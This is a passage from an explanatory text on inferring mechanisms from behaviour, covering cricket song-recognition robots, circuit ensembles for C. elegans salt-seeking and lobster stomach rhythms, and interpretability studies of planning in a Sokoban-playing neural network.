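None of these experiments shows how the recogniser measures rhythm. Webb and Reeve considered three possibilities. The first was a neuron that responds only when spikes reach it in very quick succession, as they do at the start of a pulse. The version they tried to build depended on differences of less than a millisecond between spikes, so ordinary noise would disrupt it. The second used connections that weaken with repeated use and recover during a gap. In their simulation, it responded only to the 42-millisecond song among the six they tried. The third was a neuron that resonates, responding most strongly when pulses arrive at the song's rate. That model matched a bushcricket, which also responds to pulses at half the normal rate, but experiments on *Gryllus bimaculatus* had not shown the same pattern.

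Recordings in *An auditory feature detection circuit for sound pattern recognition* (Schöneich, Kostarakos and Hedwig, 2015) pointed to a fourth mechanism. According to PsyPost's *Neural circuit in the cricket brain detects the rhythm of the right mating call*, the researchers first used a trackball to find the most effective rhythms. They then played these to females whose brains they had exposed, while recording from one neuron at a time with a microelectrode. Finding the right neuron took a couple of hours.

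The circuit combines a *delay line* with a *coincidence detector*. As *Song pattern recognition in crickets based on a delay-line and coincidence-detector mechanism* explains, the detector receives a delayed response to one pulse and a direct response to the next, and responds best when the two arrive together. The delay comes from a neuron that each pulse inhibits. When the inhibition ends, the neuron's voltage rebounds above its resting level, and this rebound is the delayed response.

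The rebound may also keep the detector from responding to a song at twice the right pulse rate. If a plain delay line held back every pulse by 42 milliseconds, a song with pulses every 21 milliseconds would also set off the detector, because the delayed first pulse would arrive with the third. With a rebound, the second pulse should inhibit the neuron again before the delayed signal can develop.

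Because each pulse affects how the circuit processes the next one, changing the first pulse of a chirp should affect behaviour differently from changing the last. Experimenters varied the length of one pulse at a time in three-pulse chirps, and the crickets' steering did depend on which pulse had changed. A recogniser that only counted pulses per second would not produce this difference.

Later work has added to what is known about the circuit. *Response properties of spiking and non-spiking brain neurons mirror pulse interval selectivity* (2022) examined how neurons respond to different gaps between pulses, and *Sound processing in the cricket brain* (2023) found evidence for a separate filter for pulse length. Both played crickets repeating loops of eight types of chirp. In the first, females steered even towards chirps with gaps of 5 or 80 milliseconds. In the second, they steered more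 strongly the longer the pulses were, with no preferred length. Yet when every chirp in a song is the same, females are selective about both gap and pulse length. Presumably the attractive chirps in each loop kept the steering gain high for the unattractive ones. A curve of steering against pulse length therefore does not directly measure the recogniser.

The same circuit may also serve crickets with other songs. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* (2021) reports that changing the parameters of a model of the *Gryllus bimaculatus* network can produce the types of song preference found in other species. This makes it plausible that evolution adjusted one shared circuit. But because a network this flexible could match the preferences of many species, a match with any one of them is weak evidence about that species' circuit.

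Webb's earlier caution about the brain neuron also applies to these recordings, since a neuron can respond to the right songs without affecting where the cricket walks. The 2015 evidence is stronger than a simple match, because it explains how the selectivity develops from one neuron to the next. The route from there to the legs is less clear, and Webb and Reeve described the connections from the brain to the motor neurons as largely unknown. *An auditory-responsive interneuron descending from the cricket brain* (2022) has since added one candidate, a neuron that responds to sound and runs from the brain down towards the body.

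### What a working robot establishes

A mechanism is *sufficient* for a behaviour if an agent with it, in a suitable body and environment, produces that behaviour. It is the *actual* mechanism if the animal uses it. Webb's first robots showed that a timing circuit was sufficient for selective approach, but the experiments on crickets showed that it was not the actual mechanism.

Webb says in her 2000 review that similar performance does not establish a similar cause, since logically any number of theories can fit the same facts. In practice, she adds, scientists are lucky to have even a few good explanations to choose between, so a new one that demonstrably works is worth having. She says biologists should treat it as a candidate and look for evidence that would rule it out. The more a robot matches the animal in ways its builder did not plan for, the less likely it is that the animal uses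 a quite different mechanism.

She also argues that building a robot exposes gaps in a theory. Two biologists wrote in 1988 that a two-eared robot that turned towards the more strongly stimulated ear could track a song much as a female cricket does. Anyone who builds it has to decide whether the turns are of fixed size or graded, and whether the robot compares its ears instantly or over some period. Webb and Reeve found little agreement on such questions despite the many studies of cricket phonotaxis. Webb adds that a robot has an advantage over a simulation because it must deal with a real sound field. A programmer who simulates the sound may leave out whatever makes the problem hard.

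Webb was critical of her own field because most robot studies had confirmed the hypothesis they were designed to test. She found it hard to name any that had compared competing hypotheses and ruled one out, and she suspected that too few researchers tested their robots rigorously. Her example of good practice was a robot lobster that tracked a chemical plume in the same water tank as real lobsters, at the same scale and speed. Several simple steering rules got the robot to the source, but its paths differed from the lobsters', so the researchers could reject those rules as explanations of the lobsters' behaviour.

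By that standard the cricket robots did well, mainly because their hypothesis was precise enough to be shown wrong. Several parts of it were right. The physics of the ears can make an animal selective for pitch without a filter in the brain. Steering can respond to single pulses, and these responses can produce a path to the singer without any calculation of a route. The hypothesis was wrong about the comparison of onset times, and about crickets not needing a separate recogniser.

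Webb and Reeve then rebuilt the controller with a fast connection from the hearing neurons to the motors. A "gate" neuron normally inhibits this connection, but when the model's recognition neurons detect the right rhythm, they inhibit the gate and free the connection. The robot turned to each pulse of a song split between two speakers. Like the crickets, it also responded more to a poor chirp within a song than to the same chirp alone, and its response to test pulses faded over several seconds. Webb and Reeve designed the gate to explain these results, so reproducing them is weaker evidence for the model than it may appear. They also could not match the exact time course of this fading with realistic settings for the connections, and they suggest that the cricket may use a slowly released chemical instead.

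The new robot did worse at reproducing the shape of a cricket's path, which it was not designed to explain. Crickets walking freely towards a song move in fairly straight segments, with pauses and sharp turns between them, while the robot approached in smooth curves. The controller may lack whatever makes a cricket stop and turn. But crickets may also steer differently in an arena, where turning changes what they hear, than on the trackball, where it does not. The robot's wider turning circle could also explain the difference. Webb and Reeve planned to move to a six-legged robot. If that robot could turn as sharply as a cricket and its paths were still smooth, the controller would more probably be at fault.

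## Worms and crustaceans: many circuits that produce the same behaviour

The cricket experiments ruled out two of three accounts of one behaviour, but accounts nobody has considered might also fit the results. The mathematician Edward Moore analysed this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states, in which each input produces an output and may change the machine's state. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment.

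Suppose a box has one button and one lamp. Machine A alternates between two states, so the lamp lights on the first press, stays dark on the second, and so on. Machine B cycles through three states, and its lamp lights in the first and third.

| Press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A (two states) | lit | dark | lit | dark | lit | dark |
| Machine B (three states) | lit | dark | lit | lit | dark | lit |

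An experimenter who stops after three presses can't tell which machine is in the box. A fourth press would identify it, but a machine with four states could match A for four presses and differ on the fifth. For an experiment of any length, a rival machine with enough extra states to count the inputs can match the original until the experiment ends and then behave differently.

This is a different problem from the one Braitenberg described, in which two mechanisms always behave the same way. Moore's rival machines would eventually give different outputs, but the experimenter doesn't know how long to wait. Moore also proved that the wait has a limit if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states. If two machines have at most *n* states each and give the same outputs for every sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs, their outputs will always match. Someone who knew that the box had no more than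 three states could therefore stop after five presses.

This limit is useless for animals. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, but even if each one were just on or off, the worm would have 2³⁰² possible states, or about 10⁹¹. Biologists have to narrow the candidates in some other way. The worm is a good test of how far they can get, because they have an almost complete map of its connections.

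### Two ways to reach salt

The worm eats bacteria, which release salt, and it uses two methods at once to crawl towards salt. In *klinokinesis*, it occasionally makes a sharp turn, called a pirouette, in a more or less random direction. It turns more often when the salt concentration is falling, so it spends less time going the wrong way. In *klinotaxis*, it curves gradually towards the salt. An observer who records only where worms end up cannot tell that they use two methods.

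Biologists knew about the biased turns before the gradual curving, which Yuichi Iino and Kazushi Yoshida reported in 2009 after following worms with an automatic tracking system. The University of Tokyo's summary of their study, *Worms reach the destination using two behavioral patterns*, describes the worms' behaviour as highly variable, which helps to explain why a gentle curve could go unnoticed.

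Biased turning and curving respond to different components of the salt gradient. Let *g* be the gradient's steepness and θ the angle between the worm's heading and the direction in which the salt concentration rises fastest. Biased turning depends on the change in concentration along the worm's path, which is *g* cos θ per unit distance, and curving depends on the change across the path, which is *g* sin θ per unit distance. A worm crawling at right angles to the gradient therefore gets the strongest signal to curve, but no signal to turn more or less often than usual. A worm crawling directly away from the salt gets the strongest signal to turn and no signal to curve.

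Iino and Yoshida simulated worms to find out how much each strategy contributed. Both strategies helped, but the simulated worms found the source efficiently only when they used the two in parallel. This result comes from a model, so it would be useful to test real worms that have lost one of the strategies.

A mutation comes close to providing this. *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* describes worms with a faulty chloride channel whose curving was severely impaired. Mutants raised at a salt concentration of 100 millimolar still biased their turns about normally, and they seem to have relied on this to reach high salt. So the worm can bias its turns without curving properly. But the two strategies share some of their mechanism. Mutants raised without salt lost the bias in their turns as well, and in well-fed worms both strategies depend on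 the same sensory neuron, ASER.

*A multi-animal tracker for studying complex behaviors* reports that pirouettes aren't fully random, so the distinction is also less sharp than the names suggest. Worms that are off course tend to change direction more during a pirouette, while worms already heading towards the source tend to keep their general direction. Some of the steering that a simple analysis attributes to random turns is therefore directed.

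### Twenty-seven circuits that steer the same way

We can observe that a worm curves towards salt without knowing how its neurons make it curve. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) tried to find many possible explanations at once. They started from the worm's *connectome*, the map of its neural connections, and looked for routes from the two ASE neurons, which sense salt, to the four SMB neurons, which control how far the neck bends.

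Almost 90 per cent of the worm's neurons lie on some route from the ASE sensory neurons to the SMB motor neurons. Izquierdo and Beer kept only routes of three steps, the shortest that let both sensory neurons reach all the motor neurons, and dropped any connection with only one point of contact. This left ten neurons in a chain of four layers: ASE, the AIY pair, the AIZ pair and SMB.

The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Izquierdo and Beer filled in the missing values with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies the best candidates so far. It scored each circuit by how efficiently a simulated worm reached the highest salt concentration, and gave no points for the curving motion. They ran the search 100 times, 17 of which failed to produce an efficient worm, and analysed the 27 best circuits.

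All 27 curved towards the salt much as real worms do. Their turning rose in proportion to the gradient across the path, which nobody had asked of them. They worked on a common plan:

1. The head swings from side to side, with the motor neurons for the two sides active in turn.
2. At any moment, one side's motor neurons can respond to a change in salt. The other side's are already at the top or bottom of their range and cannot.
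3. A rise in salt makes the bend shallower for about the length of one head swing, and a fall makes it sharper.

If the salt concentration rises while the head is swinging left, the swing back to the right is shallower. Over the whole cycle, the worm therefore veers left without any neuron having to calculate where the source is.

The 27 circuits had other things in common. Every AIZ cell responded to both rises and falls in salt, and removing any one of these cells did substantial harm in every circuit. All the simulated worms made larger corrections when heading away from the salt than when heading towards it. Izquierdo and Beer pointed out that nobody had looked for this in real worms, so it is a useful prediction.

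The circuits differed most in the AIY layer. Of the 54 AIY cells, 26 distinguished a rise from a fall, 12 responded to both in the same way, 10 responded to only one of them, and 6 did not respond at all. In some circuits only one of the two AIY cells was active, while in others each cell responded to a different part of the concentration range.

Even the signs of the connections can vary. A signal crosses three synapses on its way from ASE to SMB, and each synapse can excite or inhibit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Two inhibitory synapses cancel out, so the net effect on SMB depends only on whether the number of inhibitory synapses is odd or even. Izquierdo and Beer worked out that measuring when in the head swing the motor neurons are most sensitive would show whether that number is odd or even. That would still leave four combinations that steer equally well.

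They also proposed killing the left and right AIY cells separately. Biologists had always killed both, which in the ten-neuron model would cut every path from the salt-sensing neurons to the neck motor neurons.

| AIY cells in the circuit | Killing one of them | Killing the other |
|---|---|---|
| One responds to the whole range of salt changes | Large loss | No effect |
| Each responds to a different part of the range | Partial loss | Partial loss of a different size |
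| Both respond to the whole range | Some loss | About the same loss |

The ensemble provides a list of specific mechanisms that could produce the behaviour and an experiment that distinguishes between them, but the list is limited to circuits with those ten neurons. When Izquierdo and Beer allowed connections with a single contact, this added another 13 neurons.

### Twenty million stomach circuits

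Twenty-seven circuits are a small sample of the possibilities. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) instead chose a few values for each unknown in a circuit from the lobster's stomach and simulated every combination.

This circuit produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn and drive muscles at the back of the stomach. A pacemaker fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. All the connections between the groups are inhibitory. LP and PY fall silent while the pacemaker fires and then rebound, LP sooner than PY. The rhythm is neural activity that drives behaviour rather than behaviour itself, but it is easy to record and much the same from lobster to lobster.

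Prinz and colleagues modelled a circuit with one pacemaker, one LP neuron and one PY neuron, connected by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. Each of the four synapses that don't end on PY could take five strengths, from zero to a level that practically controls the receiving neuron, and each of the three that end on PY could take six. That makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses, which multiplied by the 150 combinations of neurons gives 20,250,000 circuits. The simulations took several months.

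They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as cycle length and the gap between one burst and the next.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | How far their synapses varied |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 (20 per cent) | All seven over the full range |
| All 15 measures within the lobsters' range | 452,516 (2.2 per cent) | Six of the seven over the full range |
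| All 15 measures within 10 per cent of one chosen rhythm | 633 | Most over the full range |

The 633 circuits in the last row all match one medium-speed rhythm. For a fast rhythm, 534 circuits match, and for a slow one, 207 do.

Stricter requirements cut the number of circuits by a factor of about 700 between the second row and the third, but they hardly narrowed the range of strengths for most synapses. Measuring the rhythm more precisely is therefore a poor way to find out how strong those synapses are. Two circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms, but every strength that Prinz and colleagues plotted differed between them by at least a factor of three.

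Producing the rhythm did constrain some parts of the circuit. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of the 452,516 circuits, although the simulations included strengths up to 100. Biologists had already found this synapse to be weak in the animal. The pacemaker's own period largely determined the speed of the rhythm, so only some pacemakers could produce a given fast or slow rhythm.

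Only certain combinations of strengths produce a working circuit. Suppose a rhythm depends on two strengths, *a* and *b*, and is normal whenever their product is close to 10. The circuit then works with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, or with *a* = 10 and *b* = 1. Each strength can vary tenfold or more, but only if the other compensates, and most random pairs fail. Averaging the two working circuits gives *a* = *b* = 5.5 and a product of about 30, which also fails. A biologist who measured each strength in many lobsters and built a model from the averages could therefore get a circuit that doesn't work and that no lobster has.

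The figure of 2.2 per cent depends on which strengths Prinz and colleagues chose to test, and they had selected the model neurons in advance for behaving properly on their own. Solutions also vary widely in another model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a newer set of simplified pyloric circuits with closely matched timing, in which seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

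### Do real lobsters differ this much?

Prinz and colleagues showed that very different circuits can produce the rhythm, but this leaves open which of those circuits real lobsters have. Evolution and development might produce nearly the same circuit every time, even if millions of others would also work. Nowotny and Rabinovich raised this kind of objection in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioning whether a database of simulations can settle how nervous systems are built. They thought the matter was still open.

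Prinz and colleagues cite measurements from real animals in which the density of a single type of ion channel, in the same identified neuron, varied severalfold from one animal to another. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) showed experimentally that suitable synapses can compensate for differences in neurons' excitability. Neither finding establishes that lobsters vary as widely as the simulations would allow.

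If different lobsters produce the pyloric rhythm by different mechanisms, the usual question, "What is the mechanism of the pyloric rhythm?", needs rewording because there is no single mechanism. A biologist who combined measurements from 20 lobsters to answer it might be mixing data from 20 different mechanisms.

### Disturbing the circuit

The simplest explanation for why different circuits can produce the same behaviour is that circuits have many more parameters than their outputs have measurable features. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the differences between such circuits "cryptic" and points out that disturbing a circuit can expose them. For example, injecting a pulse of current into one neuron of a rhythmic network shifts the timing of the others by an amount that depends on the connections between them.

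Only some disturbances can distinguish circuits that behave alike. A circuit with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10 has the same product, 10, as one with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5. A drug that halves *a* halves both products, so the circuits still look the same. A treatment that adds 1 to *a* changes the products to 20 and 15, which makes the circuits distinguishable. Choosing a useful disturbance therefore requires some knowledge of how the parameters compensate for each other.

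*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a neural network to estimate the whole set of parameter values that fit a recording, and applies this method to a model of a crab's pyloric circuit with 31 parameters. The shape of that set shows which parameter changes cancel one another out. Such circuits can tolerate some combinations of changes very well but are highly sensitive to others. The finding that gives *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* its title suggests that an experimenter will learn more by interfering with the neurons' own ion channels than with the synapses between them.

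Prinz and colleagues mention a natural version of this test. Hormones and other chemicals make the lobster's circuit produce many different rhythms, and a model that reproduces the ordinary rhythm might fail to reproduce the others. The team had not tried this in 2004, but expected that it could reduce both the number of circuits and the range of their parameters.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

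Even with the worm's wiring, Izquierdo and Beer found 27 circuits that produced the behaviour well. They did not know how strong the connections were, so it is unclear whether a better map would have been enough to identify the circuit the worm uses.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained a "student" network to imitate a simulated "teacher" network, which stood for a real nervous system. The student had the same connections as the teacher, with the same strengths. It lacked only the properties of individual neurons and synapses that a wiring map does not record, such as how strongly a neuron responds to a given input. Even so, the wiring often did little to constrain the student's activity. When they also trained the student on recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, its activity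 came to agree with the teacher's.

A circuit of two neurons shows how this can happen. Neuron A excites B with a strength of 2, and B inhibits A with a strength of 1. We know both strengths from the map, but not the neurons' gains, *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ. If *I*ₐ and *I*ᵦ are inputs from outside, the two neurons' activities, measured from their resting levels, settle at

*a* = *g*ₐ(*I*ₐ − *b*)

*b* = *g*ᵦ(2*a* + *I*ᵦ).

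| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of A and B | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.75 |
| A's activity with an input of 10 to A | 5 | 5 |
| B's activity with an input of 10 to A | 5 | 7.5 |
| A's activity with an input of 10 to B | −2.5 | −3.75 |

The two circuits have identical wiring, and A responds identically when the input goes to A, but B's activity differs by half. Someone who recorded only A could discover this by sending the input to B instead. A's response to input at B, divided by its response to input at A, is −*g*ᵦ, which gives the gain of B, and the gain of A follows. They could then predict B's activity from the recordings of A. This works only because we know the wiring. If the two connection strengths were also unknown, two measurements could not determine all four quantities.

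The teacher and student in such a simulation are made of the same kind of model neuron. In a real animal, the researcher also has to guess the right equations, and hormones may change the gains between recordings. Still, the result is encouraging for biologists, who can rarely record from every neuron. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also helps them choose which neurons to record from. In the fly, where synapse counts did not predict the order of grooming, such recordings could supply some of the information missing from the wiring diagram.

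### Models of whole animals

Several groups have built models from much larger parts of a nervous system. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* describes a worm model, based on the connectome, that curves and makes random turns at the same time. It reached the salt in all 100 trials, only slightly less efficiently than the same model without the random turns. Averaged over many tracks, its curving still followed the gradient across the path despite the random turns, which gives some support to the way biologists separate the two strategies in real worms. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* models all the neurons outside the worm's throat and compares their anatomical connections with their functional ones, which link neurons whose activity varies together.

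*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in the fruit fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. If that is right, a model larva whose neurons had the same number and strength of connections, but to the wrong partners, could pass a test that measured only the overall response. A researcher who wants to show that a model's wiring matters should therefore also test a version with shuffled connections.

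*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) went further with the adult fly. Its simulations combine a map of the brain and nerve cord with predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, which help determine whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The researchers did not train the network. This does not contradict Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, because wiring could be enough to produce a recognisable response to touch or light without determining the activity of most individual neurons. As with the stomach circuits, a model that behaves correctly may simulate many of its neurons incorrectly. Recordings the modellers had not used, even from a few neurons, would be a much harder test than the behaviour.

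### When the shared principle is enough

A biologist might reply that none of this matters very much, because we can understand how a worm steers without knowing the strength of every synapse. On this view, we only need the principle, and the ensembles suggest that very different circuits share it.

The worm results support this reply quite well. All 27 circuits make the bend shallower when the salt rises and sharper when it falls. In *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) measured how information about salt passes from the sensory neurons to the movement of the body in the same ensemble. The overall flow was remarkably consistent across the circuits, despite large differences in their parameters. The lobster circuits also have features in common. In most of the successful ones, the pacemaker inhibits LP mainly through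 a fast synapse, whose effect wears off quickly and lets LP rebound before PY. This matches recordings from the animal.

Studying an ensemble is also the best way to find such a principle. One can't tell which features of a single model are essential, but comparing 27 models at least shows which features vary.

However, a feature that all the models share may come from an assumption they share. Every circuit in the worm ensemble needs both AIZ cells, but Izquierdo and Beer had removed every route that bypasses AIZ. The real worm has other routes and might manage with one AIZ cell. The shared way of bending the neck is less likely to come from this assumption, since an earlier model without any of these interneurons used it too. Adding the 13 omitted neurons and running the search again would show which shared features remain.

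How much the differences between circuits matter also depends on what one wants to predict. The principle predicts that a worm will veer towards rising salt, whichever AIY cell is idle. It does not predict what happens when someone kills the left AIY cell, or gives a lobster a drug that weakens one kind of synapse. Those effects depend on which circuit the animal has, so two animals that behave identically beforehand may respond in opposite ways.

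Real worms that have lost both AIY cells vary more in their steering than worms that have lost both AIZ cells, and the ensemble shows the same pattern when only one AIY or AIZ cell is missing. The ensemble's variation comes from differences between its circuits, but the worms' variation could come from experimental noise or from differences between the worms. Killing the left AIY cell in one large group of worms and the right one in another would help to distinguish these explanations. If losing the left cell impaired steering about equally in every worm, the species would probably have one circuit arrangement. If the loss of each cell severely impaired steering in some worms and left it unaffected in others, different worms would probably be steering with different circuits.

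## A Sokoban-playing network: whether skilled behaviour shows a plan or a world model

Biologists have a wiring map of the worm but know few of its connection strengths. Researchers studying an artificial neural network know all of them and can record or change any unit. This makes artificial networks good for testing the common inference that an agent must be thinking ahead if it solves hard problems.

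Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Pushing each box towards the nearest target often fails.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban levels with four boxes. They gave it no rules or search procedure. It saw the board, earned rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and received a small penalty for each step. Researchers call this training *model-free* because nobody supplies or separately trains a model of how the environment responds to actions.

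The best-studied version of the network has three layers. Each layer holds 32 *channels*, and each channel is a map with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates the numbers for each square using those for that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same connection strengths all over the board. It also receives a summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It carries its numbers over from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier work.

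### More thinking time, more puzzles solved

Many definitions of planning require an agent to consider possible futures using a model. Guez and colleagues instead took what they called a behaviourist approach and looked for three abilities a planner should have: coping with new situations, learning from limited data, and making good use of extra thinking time.

The network did well on all three. It solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96 per cent for a large network without memory. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. To test thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. It then solved about 5 per cent more of them. A simpler network whose memory was not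 arranged as a map did not improve.

The gain from standing still is good evidence that the network does useful computation over several steps, but that computation need not be planning. Suppose a network spread a signal from each target that weakened with distance, and always pushed boxes towards where the signal was stronger. The signal might need several ticks to get round a long wall, so extra time would help this network too, even though it never represented a sequence of moves.

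Guez and colleagues asked how to describe a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The network plans if "planning" refers to behaviour, but if the word refers to a mechanism, we have to examine the network's internals to find out whether it plans.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did so with a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted an agent as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

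They began with *probes*, simple models trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. One set was trained to predict, for each square, the direction in which the next box to leave that square would be pushed, or "never" if no box would be pushed off it again. Another set was trained to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, or "never" if the player would not do so again. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. Such a probe calculates a weighted sum of those numbers for each of the five possible answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. It therefore has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself.

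Accuracy would be a misleading score because most squares belong to the "never" class. If boxes will leave only 6 of 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 91 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues used the *macro F1 score*, which scores each of the five classes for missed cases and false alarms and then averages the results. A probe that always predicts "never" would score about 0.19 out of 1.

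A probe might also succeed because future moves are obvious from the board. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. Adding neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly improved its predictions from the network's activity, so the information about each square is mostly at that square in the network's maps.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, a direct route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the probes' outputs predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately.

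These readings count against the spreading-signal explanation, because such a signal would give a direction at every square, including squares no box would cross. But a probe can read information that the network never uses. To test whether the network acted on these routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the probe's weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the network was using what the probes read, it should have taken the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

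| Percentage of attempts in which the network took the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The control matters because random weights often redirected the player too. With only two sensible routes, almost any disturbance of the short one may send the player along the other. The results for boxes in layer 3 are the most convincing because random weights almost never redirected a box.

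Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during training. The network began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same stage of training as the probes became able to read its plans reliably. This links the behavioural sign of planning to the internal one, although both could simply have improved with training.

### A good reading with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They tried to change single steps of the plan at thousands of moments in difficult standard levels. They raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value and counted how often the network's action changed to match.

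| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1, out of 100) | Average effect (per cent) | Best-case effect (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the player from each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

For boxes, the best-case figure counts a success if the experimenters could send the box in at least one of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. It is a fairer measure of the box probe than the average, because the experimenters' changes tended to fail when they would have made the level unsolvable.

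The probe for the next box predicts better than the one for the player's direction, but using either probe to change the network has little effect. From the prediction scores alone, one would have concluded that the network used all four pieces of information in much the same way. The network may have derived the player's direction and the next box from the planned box movements, in which case changing the derived information would do little.

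The network may still use the information despite the weak effect. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square that the box, target or player currently occupied, so the rest of the plan still conflicted with the change. Bush and colleagues changed a stretch of the player's route at every step, on much simpler levels, and redirected the player more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Walking in circles

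The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the circles gave it time to finish planning before an irreversible push. An observer might well take the circling for a fault, because each step slightly reduced the network's reward.

They examined 13,702 circles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the box plan scored 51 out of 100 as a prediction of what followed, compared with 68 at the same point in other levels. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 elsewhere. So the network tended to circle when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster while it circled, but this is only a correlation.

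Two interventions give stronger support. Making the network stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the network followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. If the network had been circling to move the player somewhere useful or to get a new view, standing still would not have been a good substitute.

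The experimenters also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller this penalty was, the more the networks stood still, while the total number of steps spent standing or circling stayed roughly constant. Some circles remained and may have been accidents. "The network walks in circles to get time to plan" describes a purpose, as "cleaning up" did for the Didabots, but it correctly predicted what would happen when the experimenters changed the conditions.

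Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In the levels that the network could solve only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

### How the network builds a route

A probe shows that information is present but not how the network produced it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's connections. They found that individual channels held the plan, so they could read it without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Some channels hold moves due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

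Of the 96 channels, they classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold planned movements of the boxes or player. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, which makes the two groups equal in size, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

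The network builds its routes with small sets of connection strengths called *kernels*. Imagine a corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6:

1. The network raises the "box right" number at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, from which one more push would reach the target.
2. A forward kernel copies the activity one square to the right, from 2 to 3, because a box pushed right from square 2 arrives at square 3.
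3. A backward kernel copies activity one square to the left, from 5 to 4.
4. Squares 2, 3, 4 and 5 now all have high numbers, and the route is complete.

Other kernels turn a route by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight. At a wall, the network writes negative values to the path channels. The same kernels spread these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow. When routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker, much as one cleaning movement suppresses another when a dusty fly cleans itself.

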